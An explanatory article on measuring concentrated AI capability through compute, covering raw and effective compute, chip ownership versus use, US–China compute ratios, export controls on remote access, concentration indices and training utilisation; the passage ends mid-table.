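# Effective compute and raw FLOP as measures of concentrated AI capability

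## What compute is and why shares of it are counted

Compute is the calculating work that chips do when a developer trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model or runs one for its users. The most capable models need so much compute that few organisations own or rent enough hardware to supply it. People who worry that AI will give too few people too much power have therefore tended to start by estimating each company's or country's share of the world's computing capacity. They treat that share as a rough guide to who can build the strongest systems.

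Such a share leaves out how well its holder uses the hardware. Some developers can use more of their chips for training than others can, and some get a better model from the same amount of arithmetic. Researchers use another quantity, effective compute, to account for differences in training efficiency. Such corrections change conclusions about who holds capability only if they are large enough, and judging this requires a few units and one or two formulas.

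### Operations, chips and training runs

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts often use as a yardstick, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. People mix up the two units, but FLOP is a count of operations and FLOP/s is a rate. A company's compute stock is the combined peak FLOP/s of all the chips it holds or can use. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make it.

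A chip's peak throughput depends on the number format, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision roughly doubles the throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks trends in AI. Comparisons between compute stocks only work if everyone quotes throughput in the same format.

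The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for training compute that companies can use to work out which parts of the EU's AI Act apply to them. Training compute equals the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times their peak FLOP/s, times their utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak they actually delivered. In one example, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to a little over 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

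Outsiders seldom know how many chips a developer ran, or for how long. They more often know the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from, and for those there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers in the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments the model processes). The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies by each parameter once per token and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations,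 bringing the total to six. The count leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, which was a small part of the total for the models in that paper. It also assumes a "dense" model, in which every token passes through every parameter.

Another example from the European Commission's guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times 3.8 × 10⁹ times 3.3 × 10¹² is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A single H100 running at half its peak would need almost five years to do that much computation, and a thousand of them would need about 42 hours. A smaller model can take more compute to train. The same guidelines list a model with only 600 million parameters that trained on 36 trillion tokens, which the formula puts at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the larger model's total.

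What counts toward a model's training compute is partly a matter of convention. To decide whether a model falls under the AI Act's strictest rules, the European Commission uses a cumulative figure that includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Companies can leave out experiments that only inform their researchers. This exclusion is sensible in a law about individual models, but those experiments also lead to better training methods. A developer can use a lot of compute learning to train efficiently, and none of it will count toward the training compute of the model that benefits.

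Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 in all. An older Epoch AI study, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found growth of 4× to 5× a year from 2010 to May 2024, so the fast growth began well before 2020. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of known runs is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six thousand times the worked example above. Developers publish few such figures, and there may well have been larger runs whose size outsiders cannot estimate.

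### What a scaling law says

Developers pay for all this because more training compute gives better models, and the improvement follows predictable patterns called scaling laws.

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from the single process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Loss measures prediction error, and it is lower when the model gives the true next token a higher probability. Perplexity expresses loss on another scale. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

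Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted their loss against model size, data and compute. When data were plentiful and the model was the right size for the compute budget, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Under that power law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% from any starting point, which would reduce a perplexity of 20 to about 14.5. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute.

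So the returns are dependable and also very expensive. This has a consequence for anyone who compares shares: a company with 10% more compute than its rival can expect a loss about half a percent lower, which is next to nothing, while a company with ten or a hundred times as much is in a different position. Multiples matter, and small gaps in share do not. (How much practical ability a given fall in loss brings is a separate matter, and harder to pin down.)

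The law is an observed pattern. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves but noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant for the loss that no amount of compute can remove. It treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

Recent figures show no flattening yet. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026),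 in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same release as rare confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still improves models. The release is weaker evidence about compute, because the chart plots loss against date rather than training compute and so cannot show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data.

Loss also covers only part of how developers make a model capable. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper, is now chief science officer at the developer Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the main run on text. But he says it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

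### Why observers count chips

If more compute increases capability, a holder's share of compute is an obvious way to measure its share of capability. Compute is also much easier to observe than the alternatives. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare it with the other inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They rate only compute high on all four of their tests: whether outsiders can detect it, whether a holder can keep others from using it, whether it can be quantified, and whether few firms supply it.

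Large stocks of AI chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, and it sits in a building that needs permits and a grid connection. The chips have published specifications and can be counted. Production is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, nearly all leading AI chips come from the factories of one company, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced production needs. The main exception is Huawei's chips, which come through a separate manufacturing chain in response to American export controls. Because there are so few sellers, estimates of shipments are a good starting point for estimating holdings.

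Compute is linked to power because it has a property that economists call rivalry, meaning that while one company's job occupies a chip, no other company can use that capacity. Algorithms lack this property, since once somebody publishes a training method, a thousand laboratories can copy it in full at almost no cost. It makes sense to count shares of chips because each chip one holder has is unavailable to everyone else. Sastry and colleagues also note that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were relatively rich in compute or had large grants from someone who was.

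Growth rates are another reason to watch the share. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, which is half the rate for frontier training runs. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. But if both trends continued and runs did not get longer, the biggest run would use a larger part of the world's hardware every year, and fewer holders of compute could attempt a run that size.

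Compute's detectability and ease of measurement are reasons to count it first, but they do not show that it is the input that matters most. Those reasons would hold even if hidden differences in method mattered ten times as much. Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability, say that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, and list algorithmic progress among the things that could undermine policies aimed at hardware.

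### Equal chips, unequal models

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each hold 100,000 H100s and nobody else holds any. Each has half the world's compute, measured by chip count. But Birch has better training methods and cleaner data, so it needs only a third as much compute as Alder to produce the same model. It can finish that model in a third of the time, or train for as long as Alder and produce a model that Alder would need 300,000 chips to match in the same time.

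An issue of Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* calls it "clearly false" that all laboratories have software of the same quality at any one time, since some have better algorithms and data than others. It describes effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. By this measure, if Alder and Birch both trained at full capacity, Birch would have three quarters of their combined effective compute.

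In practice, neither could train at full capacity, because chips also process users' requests, run experiments, sit idle until data arrives and break down. Suppose that over 100 days Alder turns 30% of its theoretical peak into useful training arithmetic, while Birch, which has more users to serve, turns 20%.

| Over 100 days | Alder | Birch | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute (chips at theoretical peak) | 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 50% / 50% |
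| Usable training compute | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60% / 40% |
| Effective compute (Alder's methods as the reference) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 33% / 67% |

Raw compute is what the hardware could do in theory, so a share of raw compute doesn't account for efficiency of any kind. Usable training compute is the part that performs useful training arithmetic. Effective compute is the compute used for training multiplied by an efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more compute a reference method would need to get the same result. Birch's multiplier is three. In this invented example, the lead depends on the measure even though the chips don't change. The companies are level on raw compute, Alder leads on usable training compute, and Birch leads by two to one on effective compute.

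A factor of three is large but plausible in this field. With frontier training compute growing at 5× a year, it equals about eight months of growth. If Birch had gained its advantage by buying 200,000 more chips, the purchase would have shown up in shipments and electricity demand. An advantage in method leaves far less evidence. It may also be easier to lose, because Alder could hire away a few of Birch's engineers and close much of the gap without acquiring more chips.

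## Whose compute counts: owners, hosts and users

Alder and Birch were easy to compare because each held and used its own chips. In practice, a chip's owner, host country and user are often separate, so a company or country can have a large share of the world's compute by one count and a small share by another.

Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that the chips are in a Norwegian data centre of Nscale, a British cloud company. The tenant is Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for an American stock listing did not directly mention ByteDance. The chips count as British by owner, Norwegian by location and Chinese by the user's parent company.

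### The share and its units

A raw compute share is a simple fraction:

raw compute share = one holder's compute stock ÷ the sum of all holders' compute stocks

Analysts usually convert a stock of chips into chip equivalents by dividing its combined peak FLOP/s by the peak of one well-known chip. A holder with one million H100 equivalents (H100e) has the same combined peak as one million H100s, whatever chips it has. Some analysts instead use B300 equivalents (B300e), based on a newer Nvidia chip. The choice of reference chip doesn't affect shares or ratios if the number format stays the same.

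Epoch AI converts between chips using their highest 8-bit speed and warns that their real usefulness depends on the work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had a 1.5× advantage over the older H200 in training and up to 5× in the kinds of inference (running finished models for users) that suit Blackwell best. It put the two near parity in many other kinds of inference, so no single conversion rate can be right for all of these jobs.

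The formula also leaves open who counts as the holder and which chips belong in the total.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (companies with very large data centre fleets), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or roughly five million H100e. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI aims to describe who controls the chips and doesn't apply strict legal or financial criteria for ownership.

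The companies that build the best-known models look much smaller by this count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud providers. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with very large fleets, but other work also uses those fleets, such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five developers used for research, training and inference. The last column below divides each median estimate by a world operating stock of 16 million H100e.

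| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

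Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its frontier laboratory may well have had less available than OpenAI did. The uncertainty intervals overlap too much to tell which had more.

The 16 million figure assumes that new chips take one quarter to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and if installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million, which is 22% of the larger stock and 30% of the smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore gives their combined share as 20–30%. It also says that all five developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute. That claim is less secure, because the newer medians in the table add up to 38% of the larger stock but 51% of the smaller.

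Rental can move a user's share quickly while ownership stays put. In 2026, as Epoch AI reported, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Moving just those 300,000 from one column to the other would raise Anthropic's lead over xAI from about 2:1 to almost 5:1 on the December figures. The owner's count would not change at all. (xAI was also planning a large expansion of Colossus 2, so the real gap need not have widened that much.)

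### How analysts build the estimates

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates sales, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that this division takes a lot of judgement. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, but it does not break that half down by company, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for the split. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Since data centres provided about 88% of that revenue in 2024, Microsoft's share of data centre sales is roughly 21%.

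Epoch AI checks its estimates against companies' capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking share of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta's figure to about 13%. It then uses Monte Carlo sampling, drawing many random values for the uncertain inputs, to find the range of plausible totals.

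Epoch AI estimates xAI's compute from its own tracking of large data centres, which relies partly on satellite images. It assigns Google's and Amazon's in-house chips to the companies that designed them, and all of Huawei's chips to China. It does not model chips smuggled into mainland China.

The hyperscalers' combined 71% is probably more reliable than the figure for any one of them. Nvidia's disclosures constrain the group total, but the split within the group depends on a few analysts, whose latest figures date from early 2025. If those analysts overestimate Microsoft's share, they will tend to underestimate Meta's or Amazon's.

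Estimating how much compute a company uses takes more guesswork, except for OpenAI, which has published the power capacity of its data centres. This was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e by assuming a mix of chips for each year. The power needed per H100e falls from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1 over the period, so OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year while its power tripled. Dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI spent on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports, by plausible hourly prices gives a similar answer.

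The boundary is arguable even here. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI takes some of the revenue without operating the chips. Adding that compute would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, according to Epoch AI. There is no power figure to convert into compute for DeepMind. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes some use of DeepMind's models, and outsiders must guess at the rest. The interval for DeepMind therefore runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

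### America and China

Comparisons between countries depend on the same choices. In a report for IFP, Pilz and Khan (2026) projected American and Chinese compute to the end of 2026 in B300e and counted it in several ways.

| What Pilz and Khan count | United States : China |
|---|---|
| Compute of the top five developers in each country | about 10:1 (interval 6–18) |
| Compute in data centres, by location | about 11:1 |
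| Compute by the user's home country | about 8:1 |
| Memory bandwidth of the top five developers | about 6:1 |

The United States is far ahead on every row. The interval around the first ratio is wider than the differences between the first three, so the gap between 10:1 and 11:1 means little. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9:1, in the middle of the same range.

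Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored numbers, limits some work more than arithmetic does. The lead over the Chinese developers is 10:1 in arithmetic but 6:1 in bandwidth, so they have about 1.7 times as much bandwidth for each FLOP/s as the developers in the lead. A count of chip equivalents therefore overstates how far behind they are in work that depends on bandwidth.

Electricity is a worse substitute for counting chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data centre capacity by the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The ratio is little more than 2:1, but these figures cover all data centres, including those with no AI chips. The paper also notes that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

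Which row to use depends on the question. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, or cut off its power, so location is a good guide to what a state could control in a crisis. Ownership matters more over the long run, because the owner decides who gets the chips when a lease ends. For judging who could train a large model next month, a count of the chips each developer is using or has available is more useful than either.

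AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strength in AI depends on how much compute a single project has, which is a reason to compare top developers as well as whole countries. It estimates that OpenAI had only 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had barely 1%. The United States and China both spread their chips across many companies and across uses unrelated to frontier models. In the group's own scenario, however, China gathers about two thirds of its national stock into one project. A top-five ratio describes how compute is divided today, and a government could make it out of date by pooling chips already in the country.

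### Rented chips and the limits on remote access

The gap between 11:1 by location and 8:1 by user comes largely from arrangements like ByteDance's in Norway. Suppose for simplicity that the United States and China were the only hosts and the only users. Chinese companies would then need to rent only about 3% of the combined stock to move the ratio from 11:1 to 8:1, and those rentals would give them a third more compute than they had at home.

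Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, based on the cloud capacity left over after American laboratories have taken theirs. King thinks the low end is more likely, given what reporters have found, and cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about 1 million. That much would raise China's compute by at least 80%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own about 1 million H100e, or just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips. In the two-country example, an 80% increase would lower the ratio from 11:1 to below 6:1, so the 8:1 figure could be much too high if rentals are larger than Pilz and Khan assume.

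Estimating the total from both supply and demand can narrow the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* aims to count every chip that Chinese buyers have obtained by any route, and a companion article estimates the total from the compute that China's models would need for training and use. The second method can capture rented chips that sales records place in other countries, but it depends on guesses about how efficiently Chinese developers work.

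American export controls now also take account of who uses the compute. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, data centres with controlled chips need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The rule adds licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers.

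If enforcement works, the count by user should move closer to the count by location, and America's lead by user should grow. The size of these changes is hard to predict, because BIS can grant licences and small rentals may not count as "significant".

The rule leaves some questions open about whose compute is whose. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, point out that American-owned data centres still rent capacity to companies that offer Chinese models to the public. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The owner and the renter of those chips may both be American, so none of the usual counts would include this compute in DeepSeek's total. Those counts are reasonable for judging who can train the next model, but they miss a good deal about whose models the world uses.

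### Putting concentration into one number

A list of shares is awkward to compare with another list. Economists often reduce it to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three holders have 60%, 30% and 10% of the compute, the index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Three equal holders would give 0.33, and a single holder would give 1. Squaring the shares gives large holders disproportionate weight, so the holder with 60% contributes 36 times as much to the index as the one with 10%.

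Ownership is more concentrated than use when the index is calculated from Epoch AI's figures. Google's quarter of the total contributes about 0.06. The other four hyperscalers share 46% and must add at least 0.05 however they divide it, so the index for owners is at least about 0.12. The five developers in the table above together contribute only 0.03 to the index for users. Even if users as large as OpenAI accounted for all the remaining compute, that index would reach only about 0.10, and it is actually lower because many of those users are far smaller.

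The gap may not last. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. In what it calls a naive illustration, Epoch AI assumes that the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and that their stock quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If they split that 80% evenly, the index for users would be at least 0.32, well above the minimum for today's owners. Epoch AI doubts that the companies could keep up such growth without an enormous increase in investment across the industry, because by then little compute would be left for them to take from others.

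## Why installed chips overstate usable training compute

The shares compared so far rest on theoretical peak throughput, which no training run reaches. For a single holder, the losses from idle chips, other work and waiting for data multiply:

usable training compute = peak FLOP/s × seconds × fraction running × fraction used for training × MFU

The last term, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the useful training arithmetic that working chips achieve, as a fraction of their theoretical peak. If 80% of the chips are running, half of those are used for training and MFU is 40%, usable training compute is only 16% of the installed peak. These losses change holders' shares of compute only if some holders lose a larger fraction than others.

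### Chips that are not running

Estimates based on sales include chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the delay between sale and installation at half a quarter to two quarters. If a stock of chips grows 2.5× a year, a one-quarter delay leaves about 20% of it out of use, and a two-quarter delay leaves 37%. For a company that quadruples its stock every year, the figures are 29% and 50%. Sales-based counts therefore overstate usable compute most for the fastest-growing companies. Epoch AI's power-based figure for OpenAI mostly avoids this problem.

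Working data centres have idle chips too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their compute. The proposed "idle" category covers downtime, new racks that have not started work, and hot spares, which are working chips kept ready to replace failed ones. The percentages in the paper's sample disclosure are invented, and real figures for idle compute are scarce.

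### Sixteen, eight or four bits

For years, developers trained language models mostly with 16-bit numbers. Some now use 8 bits for much of the arithmetic, and Nvidia used a 4-bit format for every language model it entered in a recent round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark of training speed. Each reduction in bits raises a chip's theoretical peak speed, so a utilisation figure means little without the number format.

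The utilization calculated for Nvidia's GB300 depends heavily on which peak speed is used as the baseline. Nvidia reported 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip when pretraining DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model commonly used as a test case. That same speed is about 66% of the chip's 16-bit peak, 33% of its 8-bit peak and 11% of its 4-bit peak.

The number format can also change comparisons between chip owners. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips the 4-bit peak is twice the 8-bit peak, but on the newer Blackwell Ultra it is three times as high. Switching a count from 8-bit to 4-bit would therefore raise a Blackwell Ultra owner's counted stock by half relative to a Blackwell owner's. H100s have no 4-bit arithmetic units, so their owners' counted stock would fall relative to both.

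At lower precision, rounding errors build up and can spoil training. Developers usually keep the most sensitive steps in 16 or 32 bits, which keeps training below the chip's peak low-precision speed. Formats with the same number of bits can also give different results. According to Nvidia, models trained in its 4-bit format need significantly fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy than models trained in the industry's standard one.

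### Memory, links and failures

An H100 can do about 295 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Unless a program reuses each byte many times, the arithmetic units have to wait for data. Training reuses data well because the chip can apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once, but other steps reuse it much less.

Memory capacity is a separate limit. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, its gradient and some running averages. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, so it would need about 6.5 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 81 H100s, with no room left for the data passing through the model. Each copy of the model therefore has to be spread across many chips, which must keep exchanging results.

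Those exchanges run at up to 900 gigabytes a second between H100s in the same server, but a typical network link to other servers carries only about 50. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic within a server. This is harder for the many recent models that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the model. The design reduces arithmetic, but tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold the right parts. Nvidia says that communication increasingly determines how efficiently such models scale. It has a commercial interest in this claim because it also sells networking equipment, but the reasoning is sound, since arithmetic per token has fallen much faster than traffic per token.

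Chips with the same peak throughput can have very different interconnect speeds. The H800, which Nvidia made for China under an earlier version of US export controls, has the same peak throughput as the H100 but slower connections between chips. Counting in H100 equivalents makes the two look identical. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of Chinese training runs using a lower utilisation than they otherwise would have, because of these slower connections.

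Links between sites are slower still. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, so a large run can span sites, but this takes dedicated fibre and careful engineering. A country with its chips spread over a hundred small sites could use nearly all of them to run finished models, but far fewer to train a single new model.

Large training runs also lose time to failures. In most of them, every chip must finish a step before any can start the next, so one failure can stop the whole run. The developer then loses the work done since the model was last saved and the time it takes to restart. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, but still kept the run going more than 90% of the time. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted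 about every half hour.

### What training runs achieve

MFU combines most of these losses in one number:

MFU = (6 × N × D) ÷ (number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The top line is the usual shortcut for training compute. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that each token uses. The formula leaves out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. ZeroEntropy's *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU)* explains that hardware FLOP utilisation includes these repeated calculations, so it is always at least as high as model FLOP utilisation.

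Training the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours, enough for 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the 16-bit peak, so the MFU was about 35%. Meta reported 38–43%, but its figure covers only the time the system was running, while the total hours probably include stoppages and some later training.

The table below covers four large training runs. Google, Meta and Huawei reported their own figures, and DeepSeek's is calculated from the token count, parameter count and chip-hours it published.

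| Training run | Chips | MFU against the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 2,048 H800 | about 35% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |

PaLM and Llama are dense models and the other two use mixtures of experts, which explains part of the difference. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and its figure would be about 17% if measured against the 8-bit peak. The leading American laboratories rarely publish these figures now. Lambda (2025), which rents out AI chips, puts the industry norm at 35–45%, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes 40%.

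Better software can raise MFU on chips that a company already has. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked MFU on H100s training a model the size of GPT-3. Between January and December 2024, it rose from 34% to 54% at 16 bits and from 29.5% to 39.5% at 8 bits, with no change to the hardware. Training at 8 bits was faster despite its lower MFU, because the chip's peak is twice as high at 8 bits. In December, it did 46% more arithmetic per second than training at 16 bits.

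New chips tend to work poorly for training at first. SemiAnalysis found in August 2025 that nobody was yet running frontier-scale training on Nvidia's GB200 racks, because they were unreliable and the software was immature. Epoch AI counts each GB200 chip as about 2.5 H100s based on its specifications, so a company that had just filled a building with them would have looked much stronger in a chip count than it was in training. Performance usually improves with time. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, the GB300's training speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,088 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip between November 2025 and June 2026. In one of the fixes, Nvidia sped up part of the routine that assigns tokens to experts by a factor of five.

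Careful tuning can raise utilization above the norm. Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* reports model FLOP utilization (MFU) of more than 60% on Blackwell chips for models from the Llama 3.1 family. Lambda has a commercial interest in that result, and its largest gain, a doubling, came on a cluster of only 16 servers. Very large runs have more failures and more network traffic, so they would find 60% much harder to reach.

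### Reinforcement learning

Utilisation drops sharply in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training then makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. The attempts take most of the time.

Memory bandwidth limits how much of a chip's peak compute a model can use when generating text. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the parameters from memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations for each text in progress, or one operation per byte per text. An H100 could do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If it writes 32 texts at once, it can therefore reach at most 32/295 of its peak, about 11%, however good the software is. This is why ZeroEntropy regards 8–10% as a well-optimised result. Larger batches raise the ceiling, but each text in progress needs its own memory, so the chip's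 memory capacity limits the batch size.

Suppose a developer generates samples at 10% of the chips' peak throughput and trains once on each sample at 40%. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic but 57% of the chip time, and the whole process runs at 23% of peak. If the developer discards half the samples before training, generation takes 73% of the chip time.

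Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real MFU figures well. Denain and Wu's main text assumes an MFU of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, against 15–35% for pretraining, while the simulation in their appendix uses 1–10% for reinforcement learning. This difference greatly affects estimates of how much arithmetic a given budget buys. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, their average MFU will probably fall even if their engineering improves. Separate groups of chips can generate samples without exchanging much data, so scattered or poorly connected chips are more useful for generation than for pretraining.

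### What developers use their chips for

Hardware limits may take away half or two thirds of peak compute, and allocation to other uses can take away more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Press reports attributed $3 billion to training, $1.8 billion to inference and $1 billion to research. The research figure was spread over several years in the accounts, and Epoch AI took it to mean about $2 billion of actual spending that year. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion for research and development.

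Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per GPU. With all the low values, the run would have cost about $130 million, and with all the high ones, about $1.2 billion. So the total for final runs was probably, but not certainly, under $1 billion.

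Taking $1 billion as a generous figure gives one seventh of all compute spending. If chip time followed spending and the final runs reached 40% MFU, they used

1/7 × 0.40 ≈ 5.7%

of the theoretical peak. A fleet of 100,000 H100s would do as much for released models as fewer than 6,000 perfect ones. With Epoch AI's central figure of $500 million, the result is only about 3%.

OpenAI in 2024 was not unusual in this. Denain and Wu used the share-listing documents of two smaller Chinese developers to make the same comparison:

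| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
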